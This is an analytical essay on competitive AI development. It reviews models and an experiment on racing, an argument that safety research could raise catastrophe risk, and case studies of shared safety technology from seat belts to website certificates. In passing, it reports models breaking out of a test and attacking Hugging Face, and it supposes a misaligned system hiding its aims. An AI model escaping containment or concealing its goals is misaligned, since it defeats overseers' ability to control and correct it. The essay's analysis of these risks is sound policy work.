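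As in the example above, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. It also pays for its computing and suffers a loss if there is a disaster.

Jensen and colleagues first changed the price for everybody at once. When the developers are identical, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely if, and only if,

θ > α/β

If a developer multiplies both kinds of computing by c, its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. When θ is 1.5, doubling all computing lowers s from 4 to about 3.4 and the chance of avoiding a disaster from 80% to 77%. When θ is 0.5, it raises s from 4 to about 4.8 and the chance from 80% to 83%. Research that lowers θ below the threshold could therefore make cheap computing beneficial instead of harmful, even though developers would still be racing.

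In a version of the model where the price of computing differs between developers, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants, because nobody else can compete and the winner can spend its cheap computing on safety. But a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely by giving the developer just enough computing to race harder. The result assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that valued extra performance for its own sake would keep pushing ahead even without a rival.

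When θ is high, which Jensen and colleagues think is probably more realistic, it is better to subsidize the developer that is better at producing performance than the one that is behind. Helping the laggard brings the two closer together, and both cut corners. In their example, subsidizing neither is better still when θ is very high.

When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the laggard is better because a wider gap would lead it to neglect safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case where safety gets harder as performance rises.

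Finally, Jensen and colleagues considered developers that disagree about how hard safety is. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising its more worried rival is better. If the two differ only a little, subsidising the worried one can do more harm. When they instead defined caution as expecting a disaster to cost more, subsidising the less cautious developer was often better. With a lead, that developer feels less pressure to cut corners, and its more cautious rival won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

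The equations were too complicated to solve exactly, so Jensen and colleagues tested each claim by computer on many combinations of values. They describe the results as robust observations about the model, not mathematical proofs. They studied computing that a developer can use for anything, whereas publishing a safety method would raise A, so their results don't imply that laggards should be denied safety methods. The results do count against giving laggards general computing credits in the hope that they will use them for safety.

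### An experiment with people

These models assume that developers calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the experiment, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice:

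- Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5.
- Unsafe development also paid more in each round, 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. Safe development paid 1 and 0.6.
- The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.
- The company in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 if there was a tie.
- A winner could then suffer a setback that took away all its points. The probability was the maximum risk for that race multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company had chosen unsafe development.

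The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a company that won after choosing unsafe development in half its rounds would have a 30% chance of a setback.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, so the remaining findings are more tentative.

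The clearest finding was that people responded to their rival's choices. In one analysis, the odds of choosing unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. But a separate analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs found a smaller effect, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had chosen safe development, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing unsafe development next by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each person's first choice. When a participant had just chosen unsafe development, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The experiment gives stronger evidence that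 people match a rival's recklessness than that lagging makes them reckless.

The experiment also gives some evidence on risk compensation. The group with a maximum setback risk of 10% seems to have chosen unsafe development somewhat more often than the other two groups, though a figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction. Any such effect was far too small to cancel the benefit of the lower maximum. Even a winner in this group who always chose unsafe development had only a 10% chance of a setback. In the 60% group, anyone who chose it in more than one round in six would have faced a risk above 10%, and participants in every group chose it frequently. The experiment offered only two speeds of development, which acted as a performance ceiling and limited how much participants could respond.

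Real developers also risk other people's lives, while a setback in this game hurt only the participant who caused it. And leading AI companies have more than one rival. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same kind of race with up to five players. Adding rivals had no consistent effect across the seven models. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the race, so their choices are weak evidence of what companies would do.

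### Whether safety research slows only careful developers

Risk compensation is a problem when developers adopt a safety measure. A 2026 post on the EA Forum, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, is about what happens when the reckless ones don't. "P(doom)" is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. The post has four premises:

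1. Developers with more capable AI systems improve them faster.
2. Cautious developers improve their systems more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious developers will adopt more of the safety standards that outside researchers propose.

Suppose researchers show that developers need additional safeguards that no law requires. Cautious developers add the safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones keep going. Investors back whoever is ahead, and stronger models speed up the next round of research, so the reckless developers gain ground until one of them leads. With less safety research, the post argues, cautious developers would keep their modest safeguards and stay close enough to compete for the lead. The best outcome combines strong safety research with strong policy, so that every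 developer has to slow down.

The first premise is plausible but incomplete. AI agents can already do some research, as Anthropic's alignment experiments show, and a better model should do more of it. But companies that are behind can also learn from published work and open-weight models, which narrows the gap. So far, cautious companies haven't fallen behind. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest overall scores in the AI Safety Index, and in 2026 both built models with exceptional hacking ability. They also had far more money than most of their competitors, so their success doesn't show that caution has no competitive disadvantage.

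The post calls its second premise perhaps its weakest. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 support it, and so does the post's own example, the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which stopped federal contractors from using its products. But whether the premise holds depends on what the research produces. Suppose a cautious developer spends 20% of its computing on monitoring. If research shows that it needs another 10%, the share left for everything else falls from 80% to 70%. If research instead reduces monitoring to 5%, that share rises to 95%. Lowering the alignment tax speeds up the developers that already bear it, so the post's argument applies much more to research that adds requirements than to research that makes existing ones less burdensome.

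This also means that the argument conflicts with the risk compensation objection. A single measure can't both slow a careful developer down and free it to build a more capable system, so a critic can't consistently raise both objections to the same piece of research.

The third premise holds when developers have similar capabilities, as the earlier example of five developers showed, but it can fail when their capabilities differ. For example, a leading company's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, although a less careful company might never have noticed.

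Fairly good evidence supports the fourth premise. The known users of free testing tools are mostly organisations that already cared about safety, and several less careful companies published no tests of dangerous abilities. But training on human feedback spread to almost every developer, and companies that build on open-weight models can inherit safety training without choosing it.

Uneven adoption has to cost the careful developer a good deal before it increases the total risk. Suppose a careful and a reckless developer each have a 50% chance of winning a race, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The risk is 5% if the careful one wins and 20% if the reckless one does, which makes 12.5% in total. A new safeguard halves the careful developer's risk, and only that developer adopts it:

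| Careful developer's chance of winning | Reckless developer's risk if it wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no delay) | 20% | 11.25% |
| 45% | 20% | 12.1% |
| 40% | 20% | 13.0% |
| 40% | 19% | 12.4% |

The safeguard does harm only if it cuts the careful developer's chance of winning below about 43%. The last row shows that even then, a tiny improvement at the reckless developer can reverse the result. These figures are invented, and if small delays grow into large ones, as the first premise implies, the careful developer could lose more than they indicate. But the figures suggest that a safety idea that reckless developers adopt even slightly is worth much more than one they ignore.

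The post lists several ways its argument could be wrong, including that one. Investors or business customers might prefer safer companies, for instance to avoid data leaks, though the post says such customers probably don't care about catastrophic risks. A reckless developer might also have an accident that sets it back further than caution would have. But the post says a misaligned system might hide its aims until it was too late. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can change the outcome.

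The post recommends spending more on lobbying and policy, preferably without cutting research, but with money from research if necessary. Redwood Research thinks the usefulness lost to a safety measure is an important predictor of its political feasibility, though perhaps not the main one. If that is right, laws will be easier to pass when the safeguards they require sacrifice little usefulness, and cutting the research that develops such safeguards would make the policy work harder.

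Stopping safety research might also be hard to reverse, or hard to do at all. Readers of *When is AI safety research harmful?*, an earlier EA Forum post on the same worry, disagreed about this. One view is that researchers should continue while they are unsure, because a programme is easier to stop than to start. A commenter replied that it can be very hard to stop paying people for work once they depend on it.

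### Limits on the race itself

If competition cancels part of every safety gain, limiting the race may achieve more than improving safety measures. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compared the two approaches in a model of three companies. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan took the figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range.

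The companies initially use 5% of their computing for safety. Requiring every company to use 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The gain is modest partly because Gan assumes diminishing returns, so five times as much computing produces safety knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. A shared rule on how much computing goes to capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4.1% by stretching the period from 18 months to 69.

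One company acting alone achieves much less. In Gan's model, rivals respond to its restraint by slowing down too, but by less. This is better than the EA Forum post's prediction that they would speed up, but Gan warns that their response depends on how the prize works.

Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and doesn't address how fast they develop their models. The audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, but they wouldn't slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up as before.

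In theory, if every company immediately published all its findings, including those on capabilities, none could get ahead, and the companies in Gan's model would slow to the pace they would choose together. Publishing only safety methods would leave them competing. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they released.

Another possibility is to share knowledge in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a leading state that shares some of its discoveries if a laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Cash would work less well, because the leader would stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to threaten it. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal.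 When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

A leader that has already given away its safety methods has less to offer in such a bargain. But withholding them would leave laggards more dangerous until they agreed, so a leader would do better to publish them and offer something else the laggards want, such as useful applications of AI.

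## What happened when other industries gave safety technology away

A car maker, a group of internet engineers, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US government have all shared safety technology with people who had not paid to develop it, including rivals. By contrast, the inventor of a safer table saw kept control of its patents.

### A seat belt for every car maker

In the late 1950s few car makers fitted seat belts, according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*. The belts that existed had two anchor points and ran either across the hips or diagonally across the body. According to Volvo's own history, the buckle on the diagonal type sat at the height of the ribcage, where it could damage soft organs in a crash.

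Nils Bohlin designed a seat belt for Volvo that held both the chest and hips, stayed in place under load and could be fastened with one hand. Volvo made it standard on two models in the Nordic countries in 1959, and in the front seats of all its cars in 1963.

Volvo also let every other car maker use the patent, and the company's history credits this decision for the belt's spread around the world. Volvo gives no figures for how many rivals adopted the belt or how soon, so the claim is hard to test. The Swedish patent office hesitated over Bohlin's application because another kind of three-point belt already existed, so rivals may have had other options. In the United States, car makers had at most seven years to adopt belts voluntarily before a 1966 law required them in new cars.

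A seat belt protects only people who wear it. Volvo's customers were sceptical at first, partly because older belts had been awkward and not very effective. In the early 1980s, when American cars had come with belts for well over a decade, only about one driver in seven wore one. Almost every state then passed a law requiring drivers to wear one, and about nine in ten now do, though publicity and reminder alarms also helped. Opening the patent could only remove an obstacle for manufacturers, because drivers had never had to pay for it.

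A developer can likewise obtain a free safety tool without acting on its results. Even seat belts that everyone wears may save fewer lives than expected if drivers respond by taking more risks (risk compensation).

### Free certificates for websites

Websites can use HTTPS to encrypt their connections with visitors, which stops anyone on the network from reading or altering the pages. To use it, a site needs a certificate, a signed file that proves to the browser that the server controls its web address. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files.

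*Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, describes how hard it was for small sites to get and maintain HTTPS certificates. In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one address. Site owners had to run obscure commands, prove that they controlled the address, wait for the certificate and install it, which often took over an hour. They had to repeat this every year or so, and about 20% of trusted certificates expired before their owners renewed them. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates were correctly configured.

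Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. It charges nothing, and its software does all the work:

1. A program on the website's server asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate.
2. Let's Encrypt checks automatically that the server controls the address.
3. The program installs the certificate.
4. It repeats the process before the certificate expires, which happens after 90 days.

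The short life of the certificates is partly deliberate pressure, since few people want to renew anything by hand every three months.

By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million addresses. According to ISRG (2019), which runs the service, the encrypted share of page loads worldwide rose from 39% to over 80% in four years, and was close to 90% in the United States. ISRG spent about $3 million in 2018, or about 2 cents for each of the roughly 155 million addresses that had valid certificates in January 2019.

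### How much of the rise was due to Let's Encrypt

ISRG's figures show that encryption spread while Let's Encrypt grew, but much of the increase in encryption probably had other causes. Let's Encrypt certificates accounted for only about 3.6% of new secure connections in tests with a preliminary version of Firefox. The busiest sites, which carry most traffic, mostly used paid certificates from other authorities.

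Aas and colleagues also followed about 141,000 popular sites from 2015 to 2019. The percentages here come from their counts.

| Date | Sites without encryption | Share of the group | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 62,142 | 44% | 0 |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 40% | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 34% | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 21% | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 14% | 30,229 |

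Many established sites would have encrypted their pages without Let's Encrypt's free certificates. Among sites that stayed in the top million throughout the period and now use Let's Encrypt, three-quarters had previously used another certificate authority. Let's Encrypt made the most difference to small sites, which were less likely to have encryption before.

Browsers were also pushing site owners to encrypt. Google's Chrome began to label unencrypted pages that asked for passwords as "not secure" in January 2017, and extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018. The biggest fall in unencrypted sites in the table came between those two dates. The first warning, or site owners' preparation for the second, may have contributed to that fall, but Let's Encrypt was also growing quickly in those months. No experiment has separated the two causes, and they probably reinforced each other,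 because the warnings gave site owners a reason to encrypt and free automatic certificates made it easy.

There is better evidence that making certificates free was not enough. Another certificate authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but it charged to cancel them, and nothing like the later growth followed. Aas and colleagues think Let's Encrypt succeeded because its certificates were both free and automated. If each certificate had cost even a little, companies that host websites would have had to arrange a payment for every customer. Instead, around 200 of them built Let's Encrypt into their services, so companies such as Squarespace and WordPress could encrypt all their customers' sites without asking the customers to do anything. About half of the addresses that use Let's Encrypt got their certificates through a single plug-in for cPanel,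 a website management program offered by hosting companies.

Let's Encrypt also worked with existing browsers, which accepted its certificates at once because an established authority, IdenTrust, vouched for them. A rival scheme called DANE, published in 2012, was also free, but no major browser supported it. Websites and browser makers each had no reason to adopt it until the other did, and by 2019 almost no servers used it.

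Aas and several of his colleagues helped create Let's Encrypt, so they have an interest in its success, but they are frank about its limits. One of these resembles the problem of the least careful AI developer. A browser trusts certificates from many authorities, so a single careless authority can endanger users of any site by issuing a certificate to an impostor. A free service for websites does little to prevent this. Aas and colleagues credit browser makers and security advocates with reducing the risk by imposing stricter requirements on every authority.

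### A checklist that hospitals could copy

In 2008 the WHO published guidelines for safe surgery, which a team of researchers turned into a 19-item checklist. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, team members introduce themselves, confirm who the patient is and which part of the body they will operate on, and count the sponges at the end. The checklist and its supporting materials were free to download, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*.

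Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Toronto, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% (about 56 patients) to 0.8% (about 32), and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Each hospital took between a week and a month to introduce the checklist, which the researchers described as "neither costly nor lengthy" work.

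These results make the free checklist look like an ideal safety measure. The Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) reported that by the time the study came out, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had set up nationwide programmes to use it in all operating rooms.

But the study compared each hospital with its own past instead of assigning the checklist at random, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. The researchers kept the study under a year to limit this problem. They found that the result did not depend on whether an observer was in the room, but teams may still have taken more care because they knew about the study.

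The researchers' figures also leave doubt about how the surgical checklist worked. They tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before surgery. At one hospital in a rich country, teams carried out all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Chance could explain this, or better teamwork could, since the checklist also requires introductions and briefings. The fall in deaths from 0.9% to 0.6% across the four hospitals in richer countries was not statistically significant.

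A later study looked at the Canadian province of Ontario, which made adoption all but compulsory by requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. The study compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

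The Ontario result doesn't prove that the checklist is useless. It is compatible with a drop in the odds of death of as much as a fifth, which would save many lives across a whole country. But it is not compatible with the near halving found in 2009. Several explanations are plausible:

- Ontario's hospitals had a lower death rate to begin with, which left less to improve.
- Three months may be too short for teams to change their habits.
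- Each hospital in the earlier study had a local leader, the support of its managers, and training that included a visit from the researchers. Most hospitals under a general rule get much less help.
- A team can tick every box without stopping to talk, and the form looks the same either way.
- The 2009 study may have overstated the effect, because it was small and not randomised.

The two studies can't show how much each explanation contributes. Even with all the support in the 2009 study, teams carried out all six safety steps for only 56.7% of patients after the checklist was introduced, up from 34.2% before. A hospital can copy a checklist in minutes, but it has to change how its staff work together to use it properly.

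### Locks for nuclear weapons

The US government had a different reason to share safety technology with a rival. In the early 1960s, American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. They wanted this because a weapon fired by a rogue Soviet officer could have killed Americans. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes this as the US keeping a competitor safer "to assure its own safety".

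The United States could share basic designs of the first, simple locks without giving away weapons secrets. This was harder with later locks because they sat deeper inside the weapon.

Decades later, the United States decided against sharing the locks with Pakistan. According to press reports in 2007, American officials considered the idea after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, but worried that sharing the locks would break the treaty against spreading nuclear weapons. Pakistan reportedly feared that American devices might contain a hidden switch that could disable its weapons. The United States paid for other help instead, such as equipment and training to guard nuclear sites.

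The historical record on American help with Soviet weapon locks is much thinner than the record on certificates or surgery. There is no public count of the Soviet weapons that got locks because of that help. Soviet leaders also had strong reasons to stop officers from firing without orders, so they might have built similar devices anyway. The episode shows that a government may give safety technology to a dangerous rival when the government's own country is at risk, but it is weak evidence that the gift changed what the rival did.

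RAND draws two lessons for AI from the episode. Specialists cooperate more easily when they already know each other, so talks are worth starting before anyone needs them. RAND also thinks, like Bucknall and colleagues, that it may be safer to cooperate on subjects such as incident reporting than on technical matters, where cooperation could make a rival's AI more capable. That would leave out most of the training methods that could lower the alignment tax.

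### The saw that stayed under patent

SawStop, an American company, sells table saws that can detect a finger touching the blade. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the saw senses the body electrically, then brakes the blade and drops it below the table quickly enough to avoid serious injury.

In 2003, people associated with SawStop petitioned the commission to act on these injuries, and the company brought out the technology in 2004. It patented the invention and kept defending the patents in court. Twenty years later, the technology was available only in SawStop's saws, which cost several hundred dollars more than ordinary ones, according to a press release reposted by Publicnow (2024).

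The commission spent 14 years trying to write a rule. It began in 2011 and received about 1,600 public comments (Federal Register, 2023). In 2017 it proposed a test in which a probe standing in for a finger approaches the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the saw must not cut the probe more than 3.5 millimetres deep. It published a revised proposal in November 2023.

SawStop's patents made the rule harder to defend, because a law requiring the technology might have handed the market to one company. In February 2024 SawStop offered to open one patent to the public on the day a rule took effect (Occupational Health & Safety, *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule*, 2024). Commissioners Feldman and Dziak objected in *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop's Intention to Act as a "Gatekeeper"* (2024) that this was one of more than 100 patents, and that SawStop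 had just sued Felder, a manufacturer whose safety system the commission's staff had identified as a potential competitor.

The commission withdrew the proposal in September 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"* quotes Feldman, by then the commission's chairman, as saying it would no longer pursue rules that impose unnecessary costs, restrict choice or reduce competition. His statement covered several products, and he had opposed SawStop's position before, so the rule might have failed even if the company had opened all its patents. Still, SawStop offered to open one patent only if a law created demand for its invention, whereas Volvo let rivals use its patent from the start, whether or not a law required belts.

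### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases on five features. It lists car makers and drivers separately because they faced different choices. The ratings are judgements based on the histories above.

| Case | Price to the adopter | Effort to adopt | Benefit to the adopter | Outside pressure | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belt: car makers | Cost of the parts, with no licence fee | Low | Moderate: some buyers were sceptical | Strong once laws required belts | Easy: look inside the car |
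| Seat belt: drivers | None | Seconds per trip | Strong, though many ignored it | Strong once laws required use | Fairly easy: police can look |
| Website certificate | None | Very low once automated | Moderate: visitors see no warning | Strong, from browsers | Automatic, on every visit |
| Surgical checklist | None | Low to introduce, high to use well | Moderate: most of the gain goes to patients | Strong in Ontario | Hard: a completed form proves little |
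| Nuclear lock | Own hardware | High | Strong: it keeps weapons under central control | Weak | Nearly impossible for a rival |
| Saw brake | Several hundred dollars per saw | Low for buyers, high for rival makers | Strong for users, weaker for makers | A proposed rule that never took effect | Easy: a standard test |

Removing the price helped, but it was never enough on its own to produce wide use. Drivers ignored the seat belts already in their cars, StartCom's free certificates did not make encryption common on the web, and DANE, a free standard, hardly spread. Use became nearly universal where outsiders also pushed for it and could easily see who had complied. Outsiders pushed for the surgical checklist too, but nobody could easily see whether surgical teams were using it properly.

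Being easy to check was not enough either. The saw test would have been simple to run, but no rule required it. A safety measure can also spread partly through people who never choose it, as when car factories fitted seat belts for every buyer and hosting companies switched on encryption for millions of customers.

Six cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since famous successes are easier to find than free safety technology that nobody used. Several features changed at once in each case, so their separate effects are uncertain.

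### What carries over to AI

Some AI safety measures closely resemble one of these cases. Filtering pretraining data is like fitting a seat belt at the factory, except that a company that builds on the model doesn't have to do anything to get the protection. A vulnerability scanner is like a website certificate because it protects the adopter's own customers and software can do most of the work.

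Model cards and safety frameworks are more like the surgical checklist, since outsiders can check the document but not how carefully the staff did the work behind it. Methods that keep an AI system under its owner's control are most like nuclear locks, because even a hostile government may want them, but outsiders can't see whether it uses them.

The web's experience also suggests a way to reach less careful companies without persuading each one. Cloud companies that run open-weight models for thousands of customers could switch on a free filter by default, as hosting companies did with certificates. A customer that didn't care about safety would then have to make an effort to remove the filter. This could work for small companies that rent access to a model, but not for large developers, which run their own.

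The main thing AI lacks is an equivalent of the web browser. A handful of browser makers stood between every website and its visitors, and they could warn visitors about insecure sites without waiting for a law. Nobody holds that position between AI developers and their customers. Hosting sites and app stores cover only some models, and even they would need something reliable to check. A browser can verify a certificate in a fraction of a second, but a model may score well on a refusal test after training on only ten examples.

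AI safety measures also need more upkeep. A seat belt designed in 1959 still works in a new car because crashes don't adapt to it, whereas attackers find ways around a filter. Developers also have to train a new probe for each model. Software can renew a website's encryption certificate even if the owner doesn't understand encryption, but no software yet renews a model's safeguards so easily, and a developer that lags on safety may not have the expertise to do it by hand.

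It is also much harder to tell whether AI safety measures prevent disasters. The Ontario researchers had data on more than 200,000 operations and still couldn't tell whether the checklist had saved lives. Suppose five AI developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, and a new measure halves it for all of them. It would prevent about one disaster every 40 years. Developers and regulators can't wait that long to find out whether the measure worked, so they have to rely on tests and near misses, which may not predict disasters well.

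The last few holdouts also matter more in AI than in web encryption or hospitals. When 80% of page loads are encrypted, those visitors are safer whatever other websites do, and the same is largely true of patients in hospitals that use the checklist well. But AI developers are more like the authorities that issue website certificates, because a single careless one can put everyone at risk. Those authorities improved because browser makers could refuse to trust any that fell short.
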